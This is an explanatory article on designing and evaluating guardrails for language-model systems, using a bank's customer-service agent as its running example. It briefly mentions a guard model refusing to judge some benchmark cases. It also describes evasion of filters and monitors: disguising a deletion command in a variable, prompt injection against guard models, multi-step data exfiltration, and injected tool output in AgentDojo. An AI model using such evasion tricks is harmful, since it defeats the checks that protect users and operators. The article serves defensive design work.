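# Composable guardrails for language-model systems: architecture, observability and evaluation

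## What a guardrail is and how fixed filters work

A guardrail is a check outside a language model's own training that can allow, alter, delay or stop an input, an output or an action. A language model is a program that generates text in reply to text. An agent is a language model that can also call tools, such as a database query or a payment function. The survey *Large Language Model Safety* (2024) describes guardrails as programmable rules between users and models, and includes the system prompt, which is the set of instructions a developer puts before every conversation. But a system prompt works only as far as the model follows it, so the term "guardrail" is more useful in the narrower sense of a separate check that can stop something.

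Models also learn restraints in training. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues (2023) call these "embedded" rails in *NeMo Guardrails* and contrast them with "programmable" rails, which a developer writes for one application and can edit without changing the model. They advise using both kinds.

The first guardrails came from the moderation of online comments. Developers took existing tools that scored text for toxicity or hate and applied them to chatbots. Most were fixed filters, which apply the same preset categories and rules to every request. Fixed filters are still widely used, now mostly as parts of larger systems.

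### One request through two filters

Etikala (2026), in *Add NeMo Guardrails to a LangGraph agent on OpenShift AI*, points out that a bank's customer-service agent without guardrails might explain how to commit check fraud, reply to profanity or help a customer bake a chocolate cake. Suppose a customer writes to such an agent, "You charged me twice on Tuesday. Can I have one payment back?"

Before the model receives this message, the application sends it to an input filter, which returns a verdict or a score. If the message passes, the model drafts a reply, and an output filter checks the draft before the customer gets it. If the message or the draft fails its check, the customer usually gets a stock refusal. Rebedea and colleagues built each filter as a yes-or-no question to a second language model. The input question is whether the instruction would lead a model to break moderation policies,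 and the output question is whether the text is legal, ethical and harmless. They found the pair much more robust than either filter alone.

Users mostly ask for things and models mostly supply them, so a guardrail needs to check both the prompt and the response, because a harmless question can get a harmful answer. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to buy a tiger in America and a chatbot that suggests stealing one from the zoo. The question is safe, but the answer falls under criminal planning.

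The filters can sit in different places. Etikala uses a proxy, a server between the agent and the model, which leaves the agent's own code unchanged. OpenAI offers an option where the model generates its reply as usual, and moderation scores for both input and output come back with it. The application must then check the scores before it shows the reply. The scores arrive only when the reply is complete, so if a product displays text as the model produces it, the customer may have read the reply by then.

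### Lists, classifiers and scripts

The simplest fixed filter is a list of forbidden words or patterns. A bank might block swear words, or any reply that contains sixteen digits in a row, since that could be a card number. Such lists miss forbidden words that are misspelled, and they also block innocent sentences that resemble harmful ones. For example, a warning that death threats lead to jail has much the same vocabulary as a death threat. Computer commands can be disguised just as easily. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an attacker who first stores the name of a deletion command in a variable, so that the forbidden string never appears next to its target.

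Classifiers replaced the list with a statistical model that scores text against a fixed set of harm categories. The best-known example is OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a web service that scores text sent by developers. Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) describe its original design in *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*. They took a small GPT model and replaced its final layer with eight separate outputs, one per category: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, plus three severe subcategories. The hard part was finding training examples, because only 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. So they ran the current classifier over real traffic and sent human annotators a mixture of random samples, high-scoring samples and samples on which the classifier was least certain. About 40%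 of the texts chosen this way contained something undesired, against 3.4% of a random sample.

By 2026 the endpoint covers thirteen categories and accepts images as well as text. It returns an overall flag and, for each category, a flag and a score between 0 and 1. OpenAI now tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy, not as automatic decisions to block. Its separate Guardrails library lists *Moderation* as one configurable check, and the developer picks which categories to include. The endpoint began as the whole filter and has become a detector, a component that looks for one kind of problem and reports a finding.

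Meta's Llama Guard, released in December 2023, is a guard model, meaning a language model that classifies another model's prompts and responses. Inan and colleagues labelled about 14,000 prompts and responses under six harm categories, trained a seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on three quarters of them and kept the rest for testing. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the codes of the violated categories. The probability of that first word serves as a score. Llama Guard is only partly a fixed filter, because a developer can replace the list of categories in its prompt, though its training favours the original six.

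Later versions expanded in the same way. Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists eight languages and fourteen categories, based on a taxonomy from the industry consortium MLCommons. Llama Guard 4 combines the third generation's separate text and vision models and, according to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, can also judge prompts that contain several images. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* describes a category for abuse of code interpreters, which the MLCommons list lacks. In February 2026 the model host Groq told its users that it was withdrawing Llama Guard 4 in favour of gpt-oss-safeguard, an OpenAI model that labels content according to a written policy the developer supplies at run time. This fits the general direction of the market, though one host's decision is weak evidence of it.

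Scripted dialogue rules take a different approach and prescribe what the conversation may do. NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source toolkit, has a small language called Colang for this. As Rebedea and colleagues explain it, the software handles a message in three steps:

1. A language model turns the message into a short standard description, such as "ask about refund", with the most similar of the developer's examples as a guide.
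2. The software looks for a script that begins with that description and takes the next step from it. If no script matches, the language model proposes a step.
3. The language model writes a reply that carries out the step.

If the bank's script for recipes has "inform cannot answer" as its next step, the cake request ends there. The three steps run one after another, and in the 2023 version they took about three times as long as an ordinary reply and cost about three times as much.

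NeMo Guardrails has since become more of an engine for running checks. According to NVIDIA's *Release Notes*, version 0.21 added an optional engine that runs content-safety, topic and jailbreak checks in parallel (a jailbreak is an attempt to talk a model out of its restraints). In version 0.24, a check can return an explicit decision to allow, block or transform. NVIDIA also lists a fix that shows how easily such software can fail unnoticed. When the new engine could not parse a content-safety model's answer, it used to count the check as a success, but it now reports an error.

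### Counting the mistakes

Two rates describe a filter's performance: recall, the share of real violations it catches, and the false positive rate, the share of permissible cases it wrongly flags. Rebedea and colleagues put input and output checks around gpt-3.5-turbo and blocked close to 99% of harmful prompts (the recall) and 2% of helpful ones (the false positive rate). The model's training alone blocked 93% of the harmful prompts.

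Those figures look excellent partly because of the test set. It held equal numbers of harmful and helpful prompts, and the harmful ones had the highest harm scores in their source. Real traffic contains a far smaller share of harmful messages. The table applies the same two rates to a million messages in which 0.04% are violations, the frequency that Markov and colleagues found for self-harm. This is an illustration, since the two rates and the violation frequency come from different systems.

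| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real violations | 396 | 4 | 400 |
| Permissible messages | 19,992 | 979,608 | 999,600 |

The filter misses only four violations, but it also flags nearly 20,000 acceptable messages, so only about one flag in fifty is correct. If a bank blocked every flagged message, it would annoy many customers. Having employees review each one instead would require a large staff.

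The usual remedy is to move the threshold, the score above which a finding triggers an intervention. A higher threshold flags fewer innocent messages but misses more violations. No single threshold suits every application. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film gets a violence score above 0.8. A film archive would want to let it through, but a children's app would not. The right threshold can also change over time, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind the endpoint. It warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration.

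### Where fixed filters fall short

Better thresholds cannot help when the categories do not match the deployment. None of the thirteen categories in OpenAI's endpoint covers a cake recipe or, more seriously for a bank, a reply that reveals another customer's balance. Inan and colleagues measured a mismatch of this kind in 2023, using a score that summarises performance across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect. On their test prompts, the OpenAI endpoint scored 0.666 for violence and hate but 0.035 for guns and illegal weapons and 0.085 for controlled substances. The endpoint had no category for weapons or drugs at the time, and the test data followed Llama Guard's own categories, so the gap reflects the mismatch more than the quality of the classifier. OpenAI has since added a category for advice on illicit acts, which users could not have added themselves.

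Mismatch also causes wrong blocks. Markov and colleagues label "I will kill you" as violence and acknowledge that it may be unobjectionable in fiction.

Fixed filters also handle actions poorly. When the bank's agent issues a refund, it calls a function with an account number and an amount, neither of which is hateful, violent or sexual. OpenAI's endpoint scores the arguments of a tool call when they appear in the conversation, but not the names and descriptions of tools. The classifier could therefore receive the same text for a call that closes an account as for one that only looks it up. Yang makes a similar complaint about Llama Guard, whose verdict on a command to erase a disk depends on the surrounding words and not on whether the command can be undone. Yang is promoting a rival tool and wrongly classes Llama Guard as a pattern matcher, but the complaint is fair. Llama Guard's later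 versions have a category for code-interpreter abuse, which helps with code but not with refunds.

Harm can also build up over several turns, and a filter that checks one message at a time does not take the earlier ones into account. In Yang's example, an agent reads a file of passwords, encodes the contents and then sends them to an outside address. Each step is ordinary in software work, but together they amount to theft. Some early designs could take in more context than they used. Llama Guard accepts a conversation of several turns, but its training examples came from only the opening prompt of each conversation and a single generated reply. NeMo Guardrails keeps track of the dialogue for its scripts, but the moderation questions in its 2023 version contained only the latest message or reply.

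A filter's reliability also depends on the language of the text. About 5% of the training samples for OpenAI's 2022 classifier were not in English, and Markov and colleagues had not rigorously tested it on other languages. All the data that Meta used to fine-tune the first Llama Guard was in English. Coverage has since improved. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports better accuracy across forty languages than the previous model, though its results table gives one figure per category and none per language. Llama Guard 3 supports eight languages. If a bank customer writes in a language it doesn't support, it still returns a score, with no indication that the score is less reliable.

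### What fixed filters still do well

Fixed filters are still useful because they are fast and predictable. Yang sets a target of one millisecond for the median rule check on an ordinary laptop and reports meeting it, while a check that calls a language model adds the delay of another model call. A pattern list also gives the same result for the same text every time, and nothing a customer writes can change its rules. Llama Guard lacks that protection because it is itself a language model. Inan and colleagues acknowledge that it may be vulnerable to prompt injection, in which instructions in the text under review alter the model's behaviour.

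Fixed filters are also easier to audit. When a pattern blocks a message, an auditor can read the pattern, see the match and decide whether the rule was sensible. A classifier gives only a category and a score, which tell the auditor less but can still be counted and compared. A fixed filter is often the right tool for catching a leaked card number or a forbidden command, where the rule is exact and a miss could do serious harm.

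### From filter to decision layer

A fixed filter combines the finding, the rule and the verdict. *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization (2022)* defines moderation as a function f_p(x), which equals 1 if the content x is harmful under a policy p and 0 otherwise. In a fixed filter, the supplier has chosen p for everyone. Newer designs separate the parts so that each deployment can write its own p. The part that makes the choice is the decision layer.

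Detectors run first, and each returns a finding or a score. The policy is the written rules on what this deployment permits and forbids. The decision layer applies the policy to the findings and picks an intervention. In Yang's tool, the options are to allow, warn, block or send for review. The decision takes effect at an enforcement point, which is a specific place in the software, such as just before a tool call runs. Finally, the system stores a decision record that lists what it judged, the policy version, the score and the outcome.

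For the customer with the double charge, one detector might find no abuse in the message, another might confirm that it concerns banking, and a third might check that the bank's ledger shows two payments. If the policy allows small refunds without human approval, the decision layer lets the refund call run. If the amount were larger, the same findings could lead to a review by staff, and the record would show which clause of the policy required it.

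## Scoring a message against a written policy

A policy-conditioned guard is a guard model that takes the developer's written policy as input at run time, along with the content to judge. The developer can change the rules by editing the policy text instead of retraining the model.

Suppose the bank writes three clauses for its customer-service agent:

1. The agent discusses only the bank's products and the customer's own accounts.
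2. The agent does not promise a refund until the ledger shows an error.
3. The agent may promise a refund of up to $50 at once.

After the customer reports the double charge, the agent drafts, "Sorry about that. I'll refund the $20 today." A fixed filter has no category for this reply. A policy-conditioned guard can compare it with the policy's clauses, but the clauses conflict. Clause 2 forbids the promise because nobody has checked the ledger yet, while clause 3 allows it.

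### From policy to verdict

Most of these guards handle a message in the same way:

1. The software builds a prompt from four parts: an instruction, the policy, the conversation and the required form of the answer.
2. The guard model processes the prompt. Some models write out their reasoning first, while others answer at once.
3. The model returns a verdict, often with the violated clause or a short explanation.
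4. The software extracts the verdict and any score, and passes them to the decision layer.

Developers usually train a guard for this task, because a model that has seen only one list of categories may handle an unfamiliar list badly. In *GSPR*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained a guard on 167 policies from 19 sets of categories and sampled which policies to show with each example.

The best-known model of this kind is gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced it in two sizes, roughly 20 and 120 billion parameters, which anyone may download and modify. Both write out their reasoning before giving a label, so developers can see how the model applied the policy. Developers can also set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard*, a third-party teaching page, recommends a policy prompt that defines its terms, lists what violates the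 policy and what is safe, and gives four to six short labelled examples. The model then answers 0 or 1. OpenAI also publishes ready-made policies on teenagers' safety, which cover matters such as dangerous challenges and age-restricted goods.

According to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of labelled examples still does better on complex tasks than a model that reads a written policy. A bank with that many examples may be better off with the classifier if its policy is stable, but probably not if it rewrites its refund rules every month.

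DynaGuard, a family of guard models from Monte Hoover and colleagues, checks a whole dialogue against a list of rules and gives one verdict, which is a fail if the dialogue breaks any rule. It can reason first or answer with a single token (a word or piece of a word). Its companion test, DynaBench, has 543 dialogues with about 14 rules each. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SafePyramid* that many of those rules, such as a ban on emojis, test general instruction-following more than safety. That is a fair criticism of DynaBench as a safety test, though a business such as a bank may well want to enforce those rules too.

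*OpenGuardrails* (Wang and Li, 2025) takes a narrower kind of policy, in which each request specifies which categories of unsafe content to look for and how high the score must be before the content counts as unsafe. A creative-writing site could switch off the political category while a bank keeps data leakage on, and both could use the same running model. But a choice of categories cannot express the bank's $50 limit, which needs a guard that accepts a policy written in prose.

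### What the score means

Before a language model produces a token, it computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce. A higher logit makes the token more likely. OpenGuardrails compares the logits of two candidates for the first token of its answer, "unsafe" (z_u) and "safe" (z_s):

p(unsafe) = exp(z_u) / (exp(z_u) + exp(z_s))

Suppose the agent's reply gets logits of 1.2 for "unsafe" and 0.4 for "safe". Their exponentials are 3.32 and 1.49, so the score is 3.32 / 4.81, or about 0.69. A deployment with a threshold of 0.5 blocks the reply, and one with a threshold of 0.8 lets it pass.

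The score depends only on the gap between the logits, because the formula is equivalent to 1 / (1 + exp(−(z_u − z_s))). The gap here is 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 blocks whenever "unsafe" has at least as high a logit as "safe", while a threshold of 0.8 requires a gap of about 1.39. Wang and Li also offer named settings at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. A low threshold means high sensitivity, so the names are easy to get backwards and a developer should check the number.

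A bare yes or no leaves out the model's probability for each answer. If the model outputs only the likelier word, the threshold is in effect 0.5 and the developer can't change it. A probability is less useful from a model that reasons at length first, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model writes its label. The score is then likely to be close to 0 or 1 even in a doubtful case.

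A rubric score instead measures how serious the violation is. A rubric might give 1 point for an off-topic answer and 5 for revealing another customer's balance. A cake recipe almost certainly breaks clause 1 of the bank's policy, so its probability of a violation might be 0.99, but it would get 1 point on the rubric. A reply that might contain another customer's balance could have a probability of 0.4 and a severity of 5. A threshold of 0.5 on probability alone would block the recipe and pass the possible leak.

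Few of these guards produce a rubric score. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) includes a separate output for ordered severity labels, but only for some of its tasks. Qwen3Guard, a guard model from Alibaba, has a middle label, "controversial", which counts as unsafe in strict mode and safe in loose mode. Wang and Li complain that this forces a deployment to treat all controversial content the same way.

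### Whether 0.7 means 70%

A guard's scores are calibrated if they match the frequency of real violations, so that about 70% of the cases scored near 0.7 are violations. To check this, a developer collects labelled cases, groups them by score and counts the violations in each group. If only 90 of 200 cases scored near 0.7 are violations, the guard is overconfident in that range.

The formula makes the scores for "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1, but it does not ensure calibration. A guard can also lose calibration when it moves from a test set to live traffic. Suppose a guard is perfectly calibrated on a test set in which half the cases are violations. A score of 0.69 then means the odds of a violation are 0.69 to 0.31, or about 2.2 to 1. If only 1% of live messages are violations and nothing else changes, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, and the real chance of a violation is about 2%.

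The little direct evidence on calibration is discouraging. Pitis, Alamdari and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Verification of Multiple Natural Language Criteria for Agent Governance*, trained guards with four billion parameters on synthetic calls about insurance benefits and tested them on 50 real ones. The guards let through between 19% and 26% of the violations in the real calls, usually with high confidence. Although the sample is small and comes from one industry, the finding undermines the common plan of sending only uncertain cases to staff, which would have caught few of these mistakes.

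A poorly calibrated score can still be useful, because a guard can rank cases well even when its numbers are wrong. On DynaBench, the guard that Pitis and colleagues built ranked a violated rule first in 97.6% of the dialogues that contained a violation. A developer who only needs a threshold can choose one using a good ranking and some labelled traffic. Calibration matters more when software combines the score with other detectors' scores, or when a manager uses it to estimate how many violations got through. Editing the policy can shift the scores, so the calibration check needs repeating for each new version.

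### Whether the verdict follows the policy

A guard can reach the right verdict without using the policy. For example, almost any safety-trained model will object to a message asking how to build a bomb, whatever the policy contains. *LPG* (Li, Zhao and Xiao, 2026) introduces two tests of whether a guard is using the policy.

The first test used dialogues that broke a rule, with only that rule deleted from the policy. The dialogues no longer broke the policy, so the verdicts should have changed to safe. Qwen3-4B, a small general-purpose model, changed its verdict in 64% of cases, and a version that reasons first did so in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, a specialised guard twice the size, did so in only 36%. The second test shuffled the order of the rules, which should not affect the verdicts, but DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%.

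They conclude that specialised training had eroded DynaGuard's ability to reason about policies, though they were building a competing guard. The tests show that DynaGuard's verdicts often depended on something other than the rules supplied, but the cause is less certain because it also differs from the comparison models in size and training data. A developer can still run both tests on any guard with little effort, and a bank should do so before it relies on an edited clause.

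Written reasoning helped in both tests, but it was slow. The reasoning version of Qwen3-4B took over eight seconds per case on average. The competitor, called a latent policy guardrail or LPG, tries to keep the benefit without the text. Its reasoning has three stages:

1. Work out what the user is really after, including any aim hidden behind role-play.
2. Find the relevant clauses and assess each one.
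3. Give a verdict with clause numbers, such as "unsafe, policy 3".

LPG writes out only the third stage. For the first two, it feeds ten internal vectors back into itself, each in place of a word. To make those vectors useful, Li and colleagues first trained a teacher model that writes its reasoning in full. They then trained LPG to match the teacher's internal state at the point where the verdict begins, and to carry enough information in the vectors to reconstruct a summary of each stage. Without the matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

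LPG took about three quarters of a second per case, roughly an eleventh of the time taken by the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B. On GuardSet-X, a collection of policy-based cases, it reached 96.9% accuracy against 81.7% for DynaGuard-8B, but GuardSet-X resembles LPG's training data. DynaBench is a fairer comparison because both guards had trained on similar data. On a version of DynaBench with shuffled and deleted rules, LPG led by only 72.2% to 71.8%. The same design without internal vectors scored 68.1%, so the hidden reasoning contributed something. The drawback of hidden reasoning is that an auditor can see which clause LPG cited but not why.

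### When the policy grows long

A realistic policy has more than three clauses. Pitis and colleagues estimate that New York City's chatbot for businesses was subject to more than 2,000 distinct rules. *GPT‑OSS‑Safeguard* puts the best policy length at 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, but reports that output is still reasonable with policies of around 10,000 tokens. Applying several policies at once is harder. Maginative reports that the larger gpt-oss-safeguard scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test with multiple policies, and GPT-5 scored 43.2%.

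SafePyramid is a large public test of the same ability. It pairs 1,000 conversations with three policies each, at three levels of difficulty:

- At the first level, a policy has about 16 rules and each stands alone. About half are distractors, which concern the topic of the conversation but not what happened in it.
- The second level adds exceptions, which can waive another rule, and conditions, which can make one stricter. A policy now has about 29 rules.
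- The third level expresses a similar structure through invented concepts, so that a model can't fall back on general ideas of safety. A policy has about 33 rules.

The guard must return the exact set of violated rules, about six per case. Four language models wrote the material and checked one another's work, and human experts agreed with the labels in over 90% of the sample they reviewed. Some labels outside that sample are probably wrong, so even a perfect guard might score a little under 100%.

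Zhang and colleagues ran the test in two ways. Some models received the whole policy at once. In the other version, a model judged one rule at a time, with any related exceptions and conditions already gathered for it. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the set of rules was exactly right.

| Model and method | Rules that stand alone | Exceptions and conditions | Invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
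| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5, rule by rule | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, rule by rule | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard-8B, rule by rule | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

GPT-5.5 had the best average on a measure that allows a few errors, although Claude Opus 4.7 got slightly more exact matches at the first and third levels. The scores leave out the 7.9% of cases that GPT-5.5 refused to judge. In a live system, each refusal would leave a message without a verdict.

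These figures understate how useful a guard would be to a bank that only wants to block or pass a reply, since one correctly identified violation is enough for a block. An exact match is also a harsh standard for long lists. A guard that judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, independently of the others, would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%. GPT-5.5's results at the first two levels are close to these, so much of its fall between them could come from the number of rules rather than from the exceptions. At the third level the same calculation gives 26%, twice what GPT-5.5 achieved, so the invented concepts did lower its accuracy.

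The number of rules cannot explain why gpt-oss-safeguard scored only 2% at the second level, since the same reasoning would give about 18%. The model did far better when the related rules had already been grouped. So it could apply a rule and its exceptions, but it could not find and connect them in a long text. More reasoning also helped in the harder cases. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from low to its highest setting, its score on the lenient measure rose by 5.5 points at the second level and 14.5 at the third, but hardly changed at the first.

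Pitis and colleagues took the idea of separate judgements further. Their guard processes the conversation once, then attaches each rule as a separate branch that cannot access the others. For each rule, it returns the probabilities that the conversation satisfies the rule, that the conversation violates it, and that the rule does not apply. The order and number of the rules cannot affect any verdict, so the guard avoids DynaGuard's problem with shuffled rules. On DynaBench, it scored 0.885 on F1, against 0.731 for DynaGuard-8B. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The guard can check 1,000 rules against a conversation of about 4,000 tokens in under two seconds on one high-end processor.

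But the same isolation means that a rule is scored without any exception stated in another clause. The branch for clause 2 of the bank's policy would flag the $20 refund every time because it doesn't include the exception in clause 3. The developer would have to write the exception into clause 2 or leave it to the decision layer.

This method also requires breaking the policy into simple questions, which can lose meaning. Pitis and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to rewrite DynaBench's rules as questions. Gemma 4, a larger general-purpose model from Google, scored 0.922 with the original rules and 0.807 with the rewritten ones.

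### Selecting the relevant part of a policy

Another way to handle long policies is to show the guard only the parts it needs. *RePolicy* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) organises a library of 30 policies, with 358 clauses, by the kind of operation an agent performs. The guard first receives a record of the agent's actions and a short description of each policy's scope. It then requests up to five policies, receives their full text, and gives a reason and a verdict.

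They trained a four-billion-parameter model on more than 20,000 synthetic records, first with supervised learning and then with reinforcement learning. The second stage rewarded answers in the right format, requests that included the right policy, and correct verdicts. To stop the model from memorising the policies' positions or names, they shuffled the library, changed the policies' identifiers and added decoys.

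RePolicy's guard averaged an F1 of 88.2 out of 100 across six tests with 7,369 records, compared with 84.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 76.5 for DynaGuard-4B. More than a third of the records came from a test in which every case was unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would have scored 100 on it. The other five tests included safe cases, and RePolicy's guard scored highest on three.

The guard's skill at selecting policies is harder to judge. During the reward stage, the share of requests that included the right policy rose from about 94.4% to 98.5%. But the number of policies it requested per case also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2, and a request counted as correct if it included the right policy at all, so some of the improvement may come from requesting more policies. Most of the gain in F1 came before the reward stage, when training by example alone raised the average from 58.5 to 87.0. When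 Jiang and colleagues left selection out of the reward stage, the average was 85.8, which suggests that selection added about two points.

Jev-Guard organises policies as a tree with 73 leaves, each with its own policy and labels, under four broad branches: content, cybersecurity, privacy and legal compliance. Starting at the top, a small classifier picks one branch at each fork until it reaches a leaf, then judges the action under that leaf's policy. If the governing policy is a law or a company's terms of service, the calling software must name it. The bank could ask whether a reply complies with a particular privacy law, but Jev-Guard would not determine which law applies. Each request leads to only one leaf, so an action that needs two kinds of review needs two requests.

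The classifier reached the right leaf in 93.1% of test cases. A version that chose among all 73 leaves in a single step managed 92.4%, too small a difference to show that the tree makes selection more accurate. Hu and colleagues then compared the tree with one prompt that held all 73 policies. On the 86 cases with safety labels, the tree got 66% right and the combined prompt got 79%. This seems to contradict the advice to keep policies short, but part of the lead may come from the combined prompt flagging more of everything. It raised seven false alarms among 36 safe cases, compared with one for the tree. It also took three and a half times as long, and in 115 of 128 cases it returned labels that did not belong to the relevant policy.

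Finding the right policy did not guarantee the right safety label either. In the legal cases, the tree led to the right policy all 41 times, but the classifier gave the right label in only 18 of them.

The main attraction of the tree is that staff can edit it without retraining the model, and Hu and colleagues tested whether the verdicts followed the edits. The results were mixed:

- They changed rules so that 30 actions should have received a new verdict. The classifier's safe-or-unsafe output was right on all 30, but a second output, which chooses between "compliant" and "violation", was right on only 21. When the limit for keeping data fell from 90 days to 30, the second output still marked all six affected actions as compliant.
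- They split one category into two. All four actions that needed the new distinction got the wrong label.
- They added an extra level of branches. Correct routing fell from 95% to 86%, and all the new errors were in cybersecurity.

These were small, constructed tests, but they show that a system can accept an edit without applying it correctly. A bank that lowers its refund limit from $50 to $25 should test the new clause on refunds of $20, $40 and $60 before putting it into use. In Jev-Guard, even a correctly applied edit to a leaf would not stop a refund, because a separate check with its own policy controls whether an action runs.

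### Unclear and conflicting clauses

Some scoring failures come from ambiguous wording in the policy. Clause 2, for example, forbids the agent to "promise" a refund but doesn't make clear whether "you should see the money soon" counts as a promise. The guide to gpt-oss-safeguard advises against vague words such as "generally" and "usually", and suggests sending foreseeable borderline cases to a person. This matters most for policies that apply across regions or languages.

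People also have trouble judging whether a rule applies. Three members of Pitis's team labelled 75 items from a test based on regulations without seeing the conditions under which each rule takes effect. They often marked a rule as not applicable where the test counted a violation. Most of these disagreements disappeared once the items included the conditions. Stating in each clause when it applies therefore helps both the guard and the staff who check its decisions.

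Models also make mistakes with clear clauses. Zhang and colleagues found that a common error was to match a phrase without checking who had said it or whether the sentence denied it. GPT-5.5 sometimes treated a claim that the chatbot had reported or rejected as the chatbot's own view. When a clause had an exception, models often applied it because one phrase resembled the trigger, ignoring other details that ruled the exception out. For example, a model could read an agent's "I can't promise a refund of $20" as a promise, or wrongly apply an exception because a customer mentioned $50 in passing.

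Conflicts between clauses are harder because there may be no right answer. SafePyramid's exceptions have a stated priority over the rules they modify. The bank's policy sets no priority between clauses 2 and 3, but a guard will still return a score for the $20 refund. A score of 0.69 could mean that the guard is unsure whether the agent made a promise, or that the policy both forbids and permits it. Adding "Clause 3 overrides clause 2" to the policy would remove this ambiguity, which more training can't do. RePolicy does not address the problem, since its training data gives each case a single correct policy, and Jiang and colleagues list conflicts between policies as unfinished work.

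## Combining several checks into one decision

A deployment usually runs several detectors on each message, and their findings can disagree. Suppose the bank's agent mixes up two customers and drafts, "The second charge belongs to Jane Doe, account 40718825, so I've asked for your $20 back." The topic, abuse and format detectors find no problem, but the personal-data detector finds a name and an account number. The decision layer has to turn these four findings into one intervention.

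### Separating detection from action

Separating detection from the choice of action lets the bank change a rule without changing a detector. For example, the bank may want to hide account numbers from customers but show them to its fraud team. The same detector can find the numbers in both cases.

IBM built its guardrail system, OneShield, around this separation. DeLuca, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *OneShield*, describe how it handles a piece of text:

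1. An orchestrator sends the text to all the detectors at once. Some classify it (as self-harm or health advice, for example), some extract items such as names and account numbers, and some compare it with protected documents or trusted sources.
2. Each detector returns its findings without receiving anyone else's.
3. The orchestrator waits for the last detector, then sends the text and all the findings to a policy manager.
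4. The policy manager passes the text unchanged, masks part of it or blocks it.

The policy manager uses a template for each use and jurisdiction. IBM has templates for European and Californian privacy laws, which define personal data differently. *Deploying Privacy Guardrails for LLMs* (Asthana, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that under the European template, the system treats a person's name together with a bank account number as highly sensitive and masks them. It would mask Jane Doe's details in the draft and could then send the rest of the reply.

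The policy manager has the findings from all the detectors, so its rules can combine them. DeLuca and colleagues give the example of a policy that allows people's names and slightly edgy language, but blocks a name in a sentence with any detected hate. Neither the name detector nor the hate detector could apply that rule alone. A stricter threshold on the hate detector would catch the same sentences, but it would also block edgy remarks that don't name anyone.

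The same findings can also lead to different actions in different deployments. IBM ran OneShield's detectors on more than 1,200 contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. A bot marked possible violations and held the contribution until a staff member had reviewed it. On test data, 96% of the self-harm detector's flags were correct, but only 30% were correct on the questions in these contributions, where real cases were scarce. That is tolerable when a volunteer or employee spends a minute on each flag, but it would be a poor basis for automatic blocking. DeLuca and colleagues report the accuracy of individual detectors but not of the policy manager's decisions, so the argument for separating the two rests more on convenience than on measured results.

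When a system waits for every detector, the slowest one determines the delay. In OneShield, the slowest is the personal-data extractor, which takes about half a millisecond on a short prompt. Adding a large guard model would delay every message much longer.

### Unlike detectors in LlamaFirewall

Meta's LlamaFirewall also feeds several detectors into one policy engine, but its detectors differ more in how they work. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2025), in *LlamaFirewall*, describe three:

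- PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that looks for jailbreak phrasing in text from users and tools.
- AlignmentCheck uses a large language model to compare the agent's reasoning and actions with what the user asked for.
- CodeShield searches the code an agent writes for insecure patterns, without running it.

Combining detectors let Meta make one of them narrower. The first PromptGuard was meant to catch any attempt to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about the user's goal. Its successor targets only explicit jailbreak techniques, and AlignmentCheck handles subtler redirection. On Meta's own English test, recall at a 1% false positive rate rose from 21% to 97.5%. New training data and a new training method also contributed to that gain.

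Chennabasappa and colleagues tested PromptGuard and AlignmentCheck together on AgentDojo, a public test in which attackers hide instructions in the output of an agent's tools. They used recorded runs by ten language models and counted a run as flagged if either detector fired at any point.

| Protection | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6% | 47.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.5% | 47.0% |
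| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% | 43.1% |
| Both | 1.75% | 42.7% |

AlignmentCheck accounted for most of the attacks that were stopped and most of the tasks that were no longer completed. Adding PromptGuard stopped about 40% of the remaining attacks and lowered the task completion rate by only 0.4 percentage points. However, the recordings contained only one type of attack, and nobody had adapted it to evade these detectors.

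### Five combination rules

"Flag if either fires" is one of several rules a decision layer can use. The table applies five common ones to the reply about Jane Doe.

| Rule | How it decides | Result for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Any flag blocks | One finding is enough | Block |
| Majority vote | More than half the checks must object | Release |
| Most restrictive verdict wins | Each finding has a proposed intervention, and the strictest applies | Mask, if the policy proposes masking for personal data |
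| Weighted score | The checks' results go into an average, which must reach a threshold | Depends on the weights and threshold |
| Hard gates | Failing a designated check rules the reply out, whatever the other results | Block, if personal data is a gate |

Majority voting fails here because the four detectors detect different problems. A polite tone is no evidence that the reply is free of personal data. Voting makes sense only among checks for the same problem, such as three guard models that all classify whether a message is a threat.

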